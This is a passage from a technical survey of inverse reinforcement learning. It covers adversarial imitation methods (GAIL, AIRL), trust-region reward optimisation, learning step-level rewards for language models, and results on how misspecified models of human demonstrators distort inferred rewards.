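The paper also explains why one might train a policy on a learned cost even when its density can be computed and it could be fitted to the demonstrations by likelihood, as in behaviour cloning. The reason applies to policies that are too simple to represent the data. In the earlier example, the policy is a single noisy path, and the demonstrators use two equally good routes around an obstacle equally often. Fitting the path by likelihood centres it between the two routes, which leads into the obstacle. A policy trained on a learned cost settles on one side, because the cost of a collision is high. It misses half of the demonstrated behaviour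 but acts sensibly. The argument is theoretical, and the paper has no experiments.

### Imitation without a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016) reached a similar algorithm in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* by starting from different questions. They asked which policy results from running IRL and then training on the recovered cost, and whether one could find that policy without computing the cost.

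Let $\rho_\pi$ be a policy's occupancy measure, left unnormalised, and $\rho_E$ the demonstrator's. Allow any cost function on state-action pairs, with a convex penalty $\psi(c)$ that discourages some of them. With maximum causal entropy IRL, the final policy solves

$$\min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E), \qquad \psi^*(x) = \max_c \Big[\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) - \psi(c)\Big].$$

The function $\psi^*$ measures the mismatch between the two occupancy measures. Its value is the largest gap, over all cost functions, between the learner's expected cost and the demonstrator's, after subtracting the penalty for each cost function.

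If the penalty is constant, any mismatch lets the maximum grow without limit, so the learner has to match the demonstrator exactly. The learner then maximises entropy subject to $\rho_\pi(s,a) = \rho_E(s,a)$ for every state-action pair, and the cost function consists of the Lagrange multipliers of these equalities. This is the maximum-entropy derivation with one feature per state-action pair. The reward ambiguity also appears in this form, because every occupancy measure satisfies one Bellman flow constraint per state, so one equality per state is redundant and the multipliers are not unique.

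If the penalty is zero for costs in a chosen class and infinite outside it, the formula gives entropy-regularised versions of the apprenticeship methods of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and co-authors. It also shows that these methods may not imitate the demonstrator if the class contains no cost that explains the demonstrator's behaviour.

Exact matching is useless with real data. A finite set of recordings omits most state-action pairs, and an exact match would forbid the learner from ever visiting them. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty for which $\psi^*$ becomes the best achievable score of a classifier that separates the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's. With $D(s,a)$ as the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator (they label the classes the other way round), generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) solves

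$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

Without the entropy term, the learner minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only if they are equal. The algorithm samples trajectories from the policy, takes a gradient step on the discriminator, and then improves the policy with $-\log(1-D)$ as its reward. It uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

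That reward depends on the learner as well as the demonstrator. The table shows the reward from the best discriminator against each of three learners, with the noisy demonstrator in the two rooms.

| Room and lever | Demonstrator's share of time | Reward if the learner pulls at random | Reward if the learner never errs | Reward if the learner matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, switch | 0.171 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
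| A, stay | 0.019 | 0.07 | infinite | 0.69 |
| B, stay | 0.729 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| B, switch | 0.081 | 0.31 | infinite | 0.69 |

Against a random learner, the reward is higher for the levers the demonstrator pulls more often. When the learner matches the demonstrator, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and the reward is the same for every lever. An agent trained from scratch on that reward would learn nothing. Adding the policy's known density back in, as in the GAN equivalence, would recover only the reward $\log\pi$ at convergence, which contains no information beyond the policy itself. Ho and Ermon did not intend to recover a reward, and argued that a learner whose goal is to act doesn't need one.

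Ho and Ermon's tests of GAIL therefore measure only the policy. They trained demonstrators with TRPO on the true cost in nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to running with a three-dimensional humanoid, and gave the learner varying numbers of recordings of about 50 steps each. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance on the harder locomotion tasks. On the humanoid it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60%. The two linear apprenticeship methods did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant". Behaviour cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with an arm.

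GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. It took about as many simulator steps as TRPO needed to learn the task from the true cost. Guided cost learning needs much less interaction because it fits linear models of the dynamics, but it works only where those models are accurate.

### Keeping the reward

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) wanted to learn a reward that would remain usable after training. They first implemented the GAN version of guided cost learning, which nobody had tested. This version worked only on the simplest of four tasks, because a discriminator that classifies entire trajectories has few examples to learn from and overfits them.

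Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), judges single steps instead:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)$. Maximising its total is the usual problem of maximising reward plus entropy, with $f$ as the reward. When the learner matches the demonstrator, $D$ is again one half, which now means that $f(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. Training therefore still yields a reward, but that reward is the demonstrator's advantage function, which misleads an agent in the rewired rooms.

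Fu and his co-authors therefore split $f$ into two functions:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g$ is the reward to keep, and $h$ is a potential that absorbs the shaping. The discriminator needs both to fit the demonstrations. After training, one discards $h$ and trains new agents on $g$ alone.

In the two rooms, once the discriminator has converged, $f = \ln 0.9 \approx -0.11$ for any move that ends in B and $f = \ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$ for any move that ends in A. Comparing the two moves out of A gives $0.9\,[h(B)-h(A)] = \ln 9$, so $h$ is 2.44 higher in B. Comparing the moves into B from each room shows that $g$ is also 2.44 higher in B. With $h(A)$ set to zero, $g$ is $-2.30$ in A and $0.14$ in B. The soft Bellman equations gave the same reward gap, and an agent trained on $g$ heads for B under any wiring.

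The general proof works in the same way. With deterministic dynamics, the advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $V$ is the demonstrator's soft value function. Setting it equal to $f$ and rearranging gives

$$\big[g(s) - h(s)\big] - \big[r(s) - V(s)\big] = \gamma\big[V(s') - h(s')\big].$$

The left side depends only on $s$, so $V-h$ must be the same for all states that the agent can reach from $s$ in one step. If chains of such comparisons connect all states, $V-h$ is constant everywhere, and $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant. The theorem therefore needs the following conditions:

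- The demonstrator's reward depends only on the state.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- All states are linked, in the sense that Cao and his co-authors later used for state-only rewards. The two-floor building fails this condition.
- Training reaches the optimal discriminator, which requires a soft-optimal demonstrator at a known temperature and enough data on every transition.

Random outcomes cause a problem that more training can't fix. The optimal $f$ depends on how likely the demonstrator was to choose the action, not on the state that followed, but the split form depends on the next state through $h(s')$. If one action can lead to states of different value, setting $h$ to the value function does not give the optimal $f$, and the discriminator can only approximate it. Fu and colleagues describe $f$ here as a single-sample estimate of the advantage, which is right on average, but the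 theorem does not cover this case.

They also prove, conversely, that if the true reward depends only on the state, then any reward that yields the correct policy under every possible dynamics must also depend only on the state.

### Tests in a changed environment

Unlike Ho and Ermon, Fu and his co-authors tested the recovered reward itself. They trained a new policy on it in an altered environment and scored the policy with the true reward. In a small problem with 16 states, 4 actions and one rewarding state, the state-only reward matched the true reward up to a constant, and it led to optimal behaviour after they drew new transitions. The reward learned on state-action pairs did only slightly better than random.

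In a larger test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. The opening in the wall moved between training and testing, so the point had to go round the other side. It consistently reached the goal only with AIRL's state-only reward. The other rewards encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.

The last test shrank and disabled two of the ant's four legs. The state-only reward gave an average score of 130.3 over five runs, and the ant learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs. GAIL's policy scored −58.8 when transferred unchanged, and the trajectory-based GAN scored −44.8 with a reward on state-action pairs and −43.4 with a reward on states. An agent trained directly on the true reward scored 315.5. The state-only reward was the only learned reward that got the ant moving, but its score was about 41% of the true-reward agent's, short of the "optimal or near-optimal" behaviour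 that the paper describes.

The restriction to states lowers performance in the original environment. The table gives average scores after training on 50 demonstrations, with the dynamics unchanged.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN on whole trajectories | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, reward on state-action pairs | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
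| AIRL, reward on states | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, training with the state-only reward achieves about half the return of training with the unrestricted one. This may be partly because a reward on states can't penalize large torques. The user has to choose between a reward that works better on this task and one that may still work in other environments.

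Fu et al. encountered the same problem that had kept the pouring cost from being reused successfully. A reward trained against the current policy can lose the guidance it gave earlier policies, so it guides a new agent poorly when that agent starts from scratch. They reduced the problem by keeping samples from the last 20 rounds and training the discriminator on them.

### Why adversarial training is unstable

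The table for the two rooms shows how training can go wrong. Suppose the learner first pulls levers at random and then optimises fully for the resulting reward. It always goes to B and stays there. Only the demonstrator now pulls the wrong levers, so the discriminator's reward for pulling them becomes infinite. If the learner optimises fully again, it will pull only wrong levers. Small policy steps prevent such swings, but their size has to suit how fast the discriminator learns.

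Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, argue that the game is unnecessary. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the soft-optimal policy for the reward $r_\theta$. The likelihood of the demonstrator's actions under this policy is

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{soft}}_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

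The function $\ell$ is the dual function of maximum causal entropy with its sign reversed, so training can maximise a single function. Non-adversarial methods follow its gradient, alternating one round of policy improvement with one reward step. Chen and co-authors show that several of them maximise $\ell$ or a regularised version of it, including some that learn only a soft Q-function and compute the reward from it afterwards. These Q-function methods are faster, but the reward they return depends on the dynamics, so Chen and co-authors learn the reward directly.

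The distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial methods is not sharp. Both use the same gradient, and a non-adversarial method also follows a moving target when its policy is badly trained. In practice, the methods differ in how far the reward and the policy move in each round.

### A guarantee for each reward step

Even with an exactly optimal policy, a gradient step on the reward can overshoot and lower the likelihood. Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO) is meant to prevent this. It holds the old policy fixed and considers the surrogate

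$$\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) = J(\pi_E, r_\theta) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}, r_\theta),$$

where $J$ is the total reward plus entropy. The surrogate has the same value and slope as $\ell$ at the old reward. It is never lower than $\ell$, because the old policy can't earn more than the optimal one under a new reward. Chen and co-authors bound the difference:

$$\ell(\theta) \;\ge\; \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) - C\,\max_{s,a}\big|r_\theta(s,a) - r_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big|.$$

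For $|A|$ actions and rewards between $-R$ and $R$, the constant is

$$C = \frac{2|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{(5-\gamma)|A|R + (2+\gamma-\gamma^2)|A|\log|A|}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

TRRO alternates between finding the optimal policy for the current reward and finding the reward that maximises the right-hand side of the inequality. The likelihood therefore never decreases, which Chen and co-authors call the first formal stability guarantee for IRL.

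TRRO's guarantee that the likelihood won't fall is correct but weak, because following the method exactly means never changing the reward. If no entry of the reward changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the surrogate rises by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, since each occupancy measure sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty is $C\varepsilon$, and $C$ is always larger than $2/(1-\gamma)$, so the right-hand side is highest when the reward doesn't change. For example, with two levers, a discount of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the surrogate can gain at most $20\varepsilon$, while the penalty is about $111{,}000\,\varepsilon$. Chen and co-authors say that $C$ is often too large and leads to very small steps, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the surrogate may peak at the old reward.

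The practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces $C$ with an adjustable coefficient. It measures the change in reward as the square root of the summed squared differences over sampled state-action pairs. It raises the coefficient when the change exceeds a target and lowers it when the change falls short. It improves the policy with a few rounds of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for maximizing reward plus entropy. The guarantee does not apply to PIRO, so the evidence for it comes from its experiments.

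These experiments covered five locomotion tasks and four robotics tasks. Each task had one demonstration, except one in which a robot hand turns a pen, which had ten. The table gives scores under the true reward, averaged over five runs, for some of the tasks and methods. ML-IRL is an earlier non-adversarial method that follows the likelihood gradient with shrinking steps.

| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | AIRL | ML-IRL | PIRO |
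|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5926.2 | 996.9 | 991.4 | 5382.5 | 5967.2 |
| Humanoid | 5501.0 | 508.4 | 281.4 | 5573.4 | 5954.9 |
| Walker | 5524.5 | 4158.1 | 72.8 | 4794.7 | 5643.7 |
| Hopper | 3632.8 | 3535.7 | 13.5 | 3316.4 | 3362.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 12266.1 | 1298.8 | 2251.4 | 11873.2 | 12587.4 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Hand turning a pen | 1062.5 | −8.7 | −593.9 | −251.2 | 254.0 |

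On locomotion tasks, ML-IRL already achieves most of PIRO's lead over the adversarial methods, and PIRO scores 1% to 18% higher than ML-IRL. PIRO's controlled reward steps may matter more in the mazes, where ML-IRL fails and PIRO partly succeeds. A round of PIRO takes 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

The adversarial scores deserve some caution. GAIL matched its demonstrator on the humanoid in Ho and Ermon's study, but reaches 9% here. The two studies differ in their demonstrations, task versions and tuning, and one would expect such a large gap in scores from an unstable method. The gap also means that a comparison depends heavily on how much effort went into the baselines.

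All the scores in the table measure the policy that PIRO trained alongside the reward. The tests of the reward itself are much smaller. The recovered reward map looked very similar to the true one on a seven-by-seven grid, where the true reward was the negative distance to a goal. To test transfer, Chen and colleagues learned a reward in a simulated moon landing, added random wind, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. Most but not all of the landings they show succeeded. The main text gives no scores for this test, and there is no comparison with a policy transferred unchanged.

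### Step-level rewards for language models

A language model that solves a problem step by step also fits the formalism. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition appends the token. Dynamic programming is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15{,}000}$ answers of 3,000 tokens.

Language models otherwise suit guided cost learning unusually well. Their transitions are deterministic, so the 2008 maximum-entropy formula for trajectories is exact, and they compute the probability of every token they produce, which gives the density $q$ directly. *rePIRL* uses this to train a process reward model, which scores each token of an answer rather than only the final result. It learns the reward from an expert's written solutions, whereas such models usually require labels for individual steps, or many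 sampled continuations from each step to see how often they succeed.

The reward update is the importance-sampled gradient of guided cost learning, with weights $w = e^{r(\tau)}/\pi(\tau)$. The paper also proves that its objective is equivalent to training the discriminator of the GAN equivalence. Scaling it to language models required several changes:

- The probability of a long answer is too small for a computer to represent, so the algorithm works with logarithms and normalises the weights within each batch.
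- The loss uses the average reward per token instead of the total, to discourage reward hacking.
- Answers by the learner that turn out to be correct count as expert data, and only its failed answers serve as samples. An ablation found that this made training considerably more stable and improved the results.
- The policy's reward combines correctness with the process reward, at a ratio of 1 to 0.05 or 1 to 0.1. The policy update is RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled answer with the others for the same prompt.

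These changes move the method some distance from maximum entropy. An answer checker sorts the learner's attempts, so the reward model no longer learns from the expert's solutions alone. The entropy bonus on the policy is only 0.001, while the weights are based on a temperature of 1, so the policy is far from the ideal sampler. For one of the models, training reduced the policy's entropy from about 0.80 to 0.11 per token. At 0.11, a typical answer of 1,000 tokens has a log-probability of about −110, and one of 500 tokens about −55. Unless the learned rewards offset this difference, the longer answer gets nearly all the weight in the batch.

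This kind of training also can't determine how the reward is divided among individual steps. The likelihood of an answer depends only on its total reward, so a reward that credits each sound step and one that gives the same total at the last token, which differ by potential shaping, fit the demonstrations equally well. AIRL's remedy of making the reward depend only on the state doesn't help here. Each state contains the whole text so far and so has only one predecessor. A reward on states can then express everything that a reward on tokens can, and the linking condition fails. How the reward is spread over the steps therefore depends on the network and its training. The ambiguity does less harm than in the two rooms, because appending a token works the same way everywhere and won't change.

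The experiments used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base. The training data contained 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems, with four solutions to each written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on five mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. The step-search baseline is a process reward model trained on sampled continuations, and PRIME learns its process reward from the correctness of final answers.

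| Method | 3B, maths | 3B, coding | 4B, maths | 4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| RLOO on correctness alone | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Cloning, then RLOO | 25.7 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| Step search | 30.7 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| PRIME | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| *rePIRL* | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

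Copying the expert's solutions made both models worse, while learning a reward from the same solutions helped. Compared with RLOO on correctness alone, the learned reward raised the smaller model's score by 1.8 points in mathematics (the text gives 2.8, which doesn't match the averages) and 3.6 in coding. The larger model gained 3.2 points in mathematics and 4.3 in coding, but 1.2 of the 3.2 points came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Training the smaller model on mathematics with the learned reward took 13.3 hours, against 9 for RLOO alone and 14.6 for PRIME.

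These scores measure the policy, but *rePIRL* also tests the reward on its own. The researchers froze the reward model and used it to train a fresh copy of the 4B base model on the MATH dataset, with no information about which answers were correct. The trained model performed comparably to one trained on correctness. On problems the base model could not solve, the frozen reward produced progress early in training, when a reward for correct answers gave almost no signal because hardly any answers were correct. On AIME 2024, using the reward model to choose among candidate answers also worked better than majority voting.

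This is stronger evidence about a recovered reward than most of the robotics studies offer, because a new policy learned from the reward alone. The paper concludes that the method recovers the latent reward behind the expert's behaviour, but the tests can't establish this. Nobody knows what reward, if any, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions maximise, and a reward model that had only learned to recognise correct answers would also pass. All three tests score only whole answers, so they don't show whether the reward drops at the step where an argument goes wrong.

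## When the demonstrator does not fit the noise model

Guided cost learning and adversarial IRL changed how one fits a reward, but they kept the demonstrator of maximum-entropy IRL, who errs according to a formula. If $a^*$ is his best action in a state and $a$ is any other, then

$$\log\frac{\pi(a^*\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a^*) - Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)}{\alpha}.$$

Entropy maximisation yields this formula, but whether it describes a person is an empirical question. The log-odds of a mistake must fall in proportion to the reward it loses, and a single temperature $\alpha$ must hold in every state. In the two rooms, the noisy demonstrator loses 2.20 in reward by pulling the wrong lever, and he pulls it 10% of the time. The formula predicts that he makes a mistake that loses twice as much 1.2% of the time, and one that loses three times as much 0.14% of the time.

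Suppose instead that the demonstrator's hand slips once in ten pulls, whatever is at stake. He prefers room B to room A by 1 in one building and by 100 in another. His recordings look the same in both, so the observer infers a gap of 2.44 for each. Both inferred rewards rank the rooms correctly, but an agent that relied on them and could help him in only one building would have no reason to choose the one where he has a hundred times more to gain.

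Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2021 study by Orsini and others that found observable differences between human demonstrations and data generated from the standard models. The noise model can still be useful when it is only roughly right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved global route quality by 16–24%. That figure measures the quality of the recommendations, and a reward function can recommend good routes even if it gets the strength of many preferences wrong.

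### Temperature and scale

Doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves the ratio in the formula unchanged, so the noisy demonstrator's inferred preference for B doubles from 2.44 to 4.88 when we double the assumed temperature. Rewiring the levers doesn't show which pair of reward and temperature is right, because both pairs predict the same behaviour under any dynamics. Economists fix the scale by convention. Kang, for example, sets the spread of the chooser's random payoffs to 1, so the reward is measured in units of that spread.

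A wrong temperature rescales the learned reward but does not change how it ranks policies. The error matters when someone compares two people's rewards or adds the learned reward to another one, such as a penalty for energy use.

A payoff of known size can fix the scale. Suppose the observer charges the demonstrator 1 dollar each time he pulls the lever towards B, and his odds of pulling it drop from 9:1 to 3:1. The log-odds have fallen by $\ln 3$, so the temperature is $1/\ln 3 \approx 0.91$ dollars and his preference for B is worth 2.22 dollars per step. This assumes that the observer knows exactly how much he cares about the fee.

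### Which departures are harmless

Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper treats a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The demonstrator follows one such function, while the observer assumes another and infers a reward that reproduces the recorded policy under it. The assumption is robust if the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one, meaning that it has the same optimal policies or, under a stricter definition, ranks all policies in the same order.

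They analyse three models: exact optimality, maximum causal entropy, and the action-based model from the taxi comparison, which they call Boltzmann-rational and which uses the ordinary $Q^*$ instead of the soft one. The table lists the departures that each model tolerates when the observer knows the dynamics and the discount.

| Observer's model | Optimal policies still correct | Ranking of all policies still correct |
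|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | No departure | Not guaranteed even without a departure |
| Action-based | Any demonstrator who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong temperature only |

If a demonstrator's hand slips at a constant rate, the action-based model still meets the weaker standard, since the reward it infers has the right optimal policy. This guarantee has limited value. When the demonstrator takes the best action most often in every state, an observer can find the optimal policy by copying his most frequent action, without inferring any reward. The reward is needed only for questions such as which of two imperfect policies is better, and it is reliable for those only if the model is correct except perhaps for its temperature.

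Maximum causal entropy can fail even by the weaker standard, because a soft-optimal agent values having options. Suppose, with no discounting, that a left door leads to a room with one lever worth 0, and a right door leads to a room with ten levers worth 1 each. An action-based demonstrator goes right with probability 0.73, because a difference of 1 in value gives odds of $e$ to 1. A soft-optimal agent would add $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ to the value of the right-hand room because it has ten levers. An observer who assumes the demonstrator is soft-optimal will infer that the levers on the right are worth $1 - 2.30 = -1.30$ each, and an agent that maximises this inferred reward will go left.

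### Small errors in the discount or the dynamics

These results only distinguish correct rewards from incorrect ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a slightly wrong assumption about the demonstrator can give a very wrong reward. The paper measures error by the STARC distance, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance also limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. If the observer's discount differs from the demonstrator's by any amount, no bound below 0.5 holds on the error in the recovered reward. This is true for exact optimality, the action-based model and maximum causal entropy, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

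Reward recovery can fail when the observer assumes the wrong discount, because potential shaping cancels only at the discount used to construct it. Suppose a walker can go straight to an exit or take a detour through a garden, and the detour is worse by 1. Add $0.9x$ to the reward for entering the garden and subtract $x$ from the reward for leaving it. A walker with a discount of 0.9 behaves exactly as before. At a discount of 0.89, the detour gains $0.01x$, so with $x = 200$ it is now better by 1. An observer who assumes 0.89 sees the same walk under both rewards, so they must give the same answer for both, even though the best route at that discount is different for each reward.

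But this walker would have to receive 180 for entering the garden and lose 200 on leaving it, when the actual choice is about a difference of 1. A reward that depends only on the room cannot include such offsetting rewards. In the two rooms, changing the assumed discount from 0.9 to 0.89 moves the inferred gap only from 2.44 to 2.47. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition covers the worst case and that restricting the rewards may avoid the problem if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

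The same bound applies to any error in the assumed dynamics. Skalse and Abate's example is a grid that wraps around at its edges and has a slippery floor, on which an agent that chooses "right" moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If the observer wrongly believes that the floor isn't slippery, they will expect going right to earn 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. As with the lift, the problem comes from rewards that depend on where the agent lands.

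Their remaining negative result is that no continuous model, including maximum causal entropy, guarantees a good reward when the observed policy contains small errors, as it does in every finite recording. A demonstrator who heads for B 50.1% of the time and one who does so 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences but almost the same policy. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't help, since shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour. The effect is small for a demonstrator with a clear preference. If the noisy demonstrator's true rate is 89% or 91% instead of 90%, the gap is 2.32 or 2.57.

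### Fitting rewards under a wrong model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too have a worst-case theorem. With continuous actions, they can construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. They do this by changing the demonstrator's behaviour only in a tiny interval around each recorded action. In their example, people with one extreme reward are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action in that interval. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

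Their positive theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters $\theta$, with a constant $c$. Once an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it can therefore never become more likely again, and they give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. They also assume that only one reward fits the data best. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error of the estimate is at most $2/c$ times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the demonstrator's policy. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have more than one best-fitting reward, and that the squared difference between two rewards is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies.

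Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence from a wrong discount is at most proportional to the error in the discount. For the two rooms, with discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is about 4.4, while the actual divergence is about 0.00003. The bound shows that the error vanishes as the model improves, but here it is too loose to estimate the size of the error.

Their experiments are more informative. In three grid worlds, an agent could walk past lava to a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated this randomness or were too short-sighted, but the observer's model of them included neither flaw. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew with the divergence between model and demonstrator, but less than proportionally. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing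 game, with demonstrators who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning.

Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to copy them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The unknown reward was the location of the landing pad. As the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the copied human policy, the error in the inferred location fell. This supports their claim that better models of people give more accurate reward estimates. But the test involved a single unknown number, and the model they moved towards was the demonstrator itself, which no observer has.

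*Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, compares an observer who knows the demonstrator's bias with one who always assumes the action-based model. On random MDPs and a driving task, the wrong assumption hurt inference far more than the choice among biases did. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a better one is beyond his planning range. The action-based observer concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good. Hong and colleagues report that the same work also found that a biased demonstrator can be more informative than an optimal one if the observer knows the bias. This fits the two-room example, where only a demonstrator's errors reveal how strongly he prefers B.

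Observers can also be wrong about what the demonstrator thought he could do. Someone who takes the lift because he doesn't know about the stairs may look as though he dislikes stairs. Freedman, Shah and Dragan study this in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), and Skalse and Abate describe some of the resulting errors as catastrophic.

### Preferences and irrationality

An observer might hope to learn the demonstrator's biases from his behaviour too, instead of assuming them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't supply them, even with a general preference for simple explanations. Their argument runs as follows:

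1. A person's behaviour results from a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all biases. The observer sees only the policy $p(R)$. Suppose he knows this policy and the environment perfectly.
2. Every reward is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.
3. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair of planner and reward that the shortest computer program can describe.
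4. Since every compatible pair generates the policy, none can be much simpler than the policy. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner produces the policy anyway. In another, he wants only to take exactly the actions he takes, and always does what he wants. In the last, he hates those actions and always does what he hates most.
5. Reversing the sign of any reward and making its planner pursue the opposite of what it is given changes nothing in the behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a reward from its negative.
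6. The explanation that people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what they will pay for wine less.

A man who pulls levers to choose between rooms A and B, and always goes to B, may want B and plan well, or he may want A and always choose the worst action for getting it. Changing which lever leads to which room can show whether he prefers a room or a lever, but it can't distinguish these two explanations, because he would find the new way to B under either one. To tell them apart, observers would need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't provide these.

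Steps 2 and 5 have short proofs, although step 5 depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol, but they consider such a language unreasonable. Step 6 is a conjecture, which they support with examples of how complicated and variable human judgments of rationality are.

They answer several other objections. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the planner that ignores the reward, since it runs as fast as the policy. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes the three absurd pairs, but not mixtures that use one pair in some states and another in the rest, nor the reversed pair of step 5. They argue that people can infer each other's wishes every day only because they share assumptions beyond simplicity. Looking inside the agent might help. A poker player who calls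 because she has estimated her odds from the cards probably wants money, and one who calls because her opponent seems confident may want him to win. But the observer would have to know what the quantities inside her head represent.

A weak assumption can rule out the reversed pair. Skalse and Abate's result for the action-based model requires only that people take their best actions most often, which excludes the man who wants A and always goes to B. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the observer can't deduce this assumption from behaviour, but few people would dispute it for simple tasks. Assumptions about the size and form of mistakes are much harder to justify, and the size of the inferred preferences depends on them. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn such biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without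 prior knowledge.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Several demonstrators allow a compromise. If they share a reward, the observer can keep the exponential formula but give each person their own parameters. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), each demonstrator has an expertise level between 0 and 1 in each state, where 1 means the optimal policy and a value near 0 means nearly random actions. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, bring this into maximum causal entropy in a method called IRLEED. Demonstrator $i$ acts on a distorted reward $r + \epsilon_i$ with precision $\beta_i$, the inverse of a temperature:

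$$\pi_i(a\mid s) \;\propto\; e^{\beta_i\, Q^{\text{soft}}_{r+\epsilon_i}(s,a)}.$$

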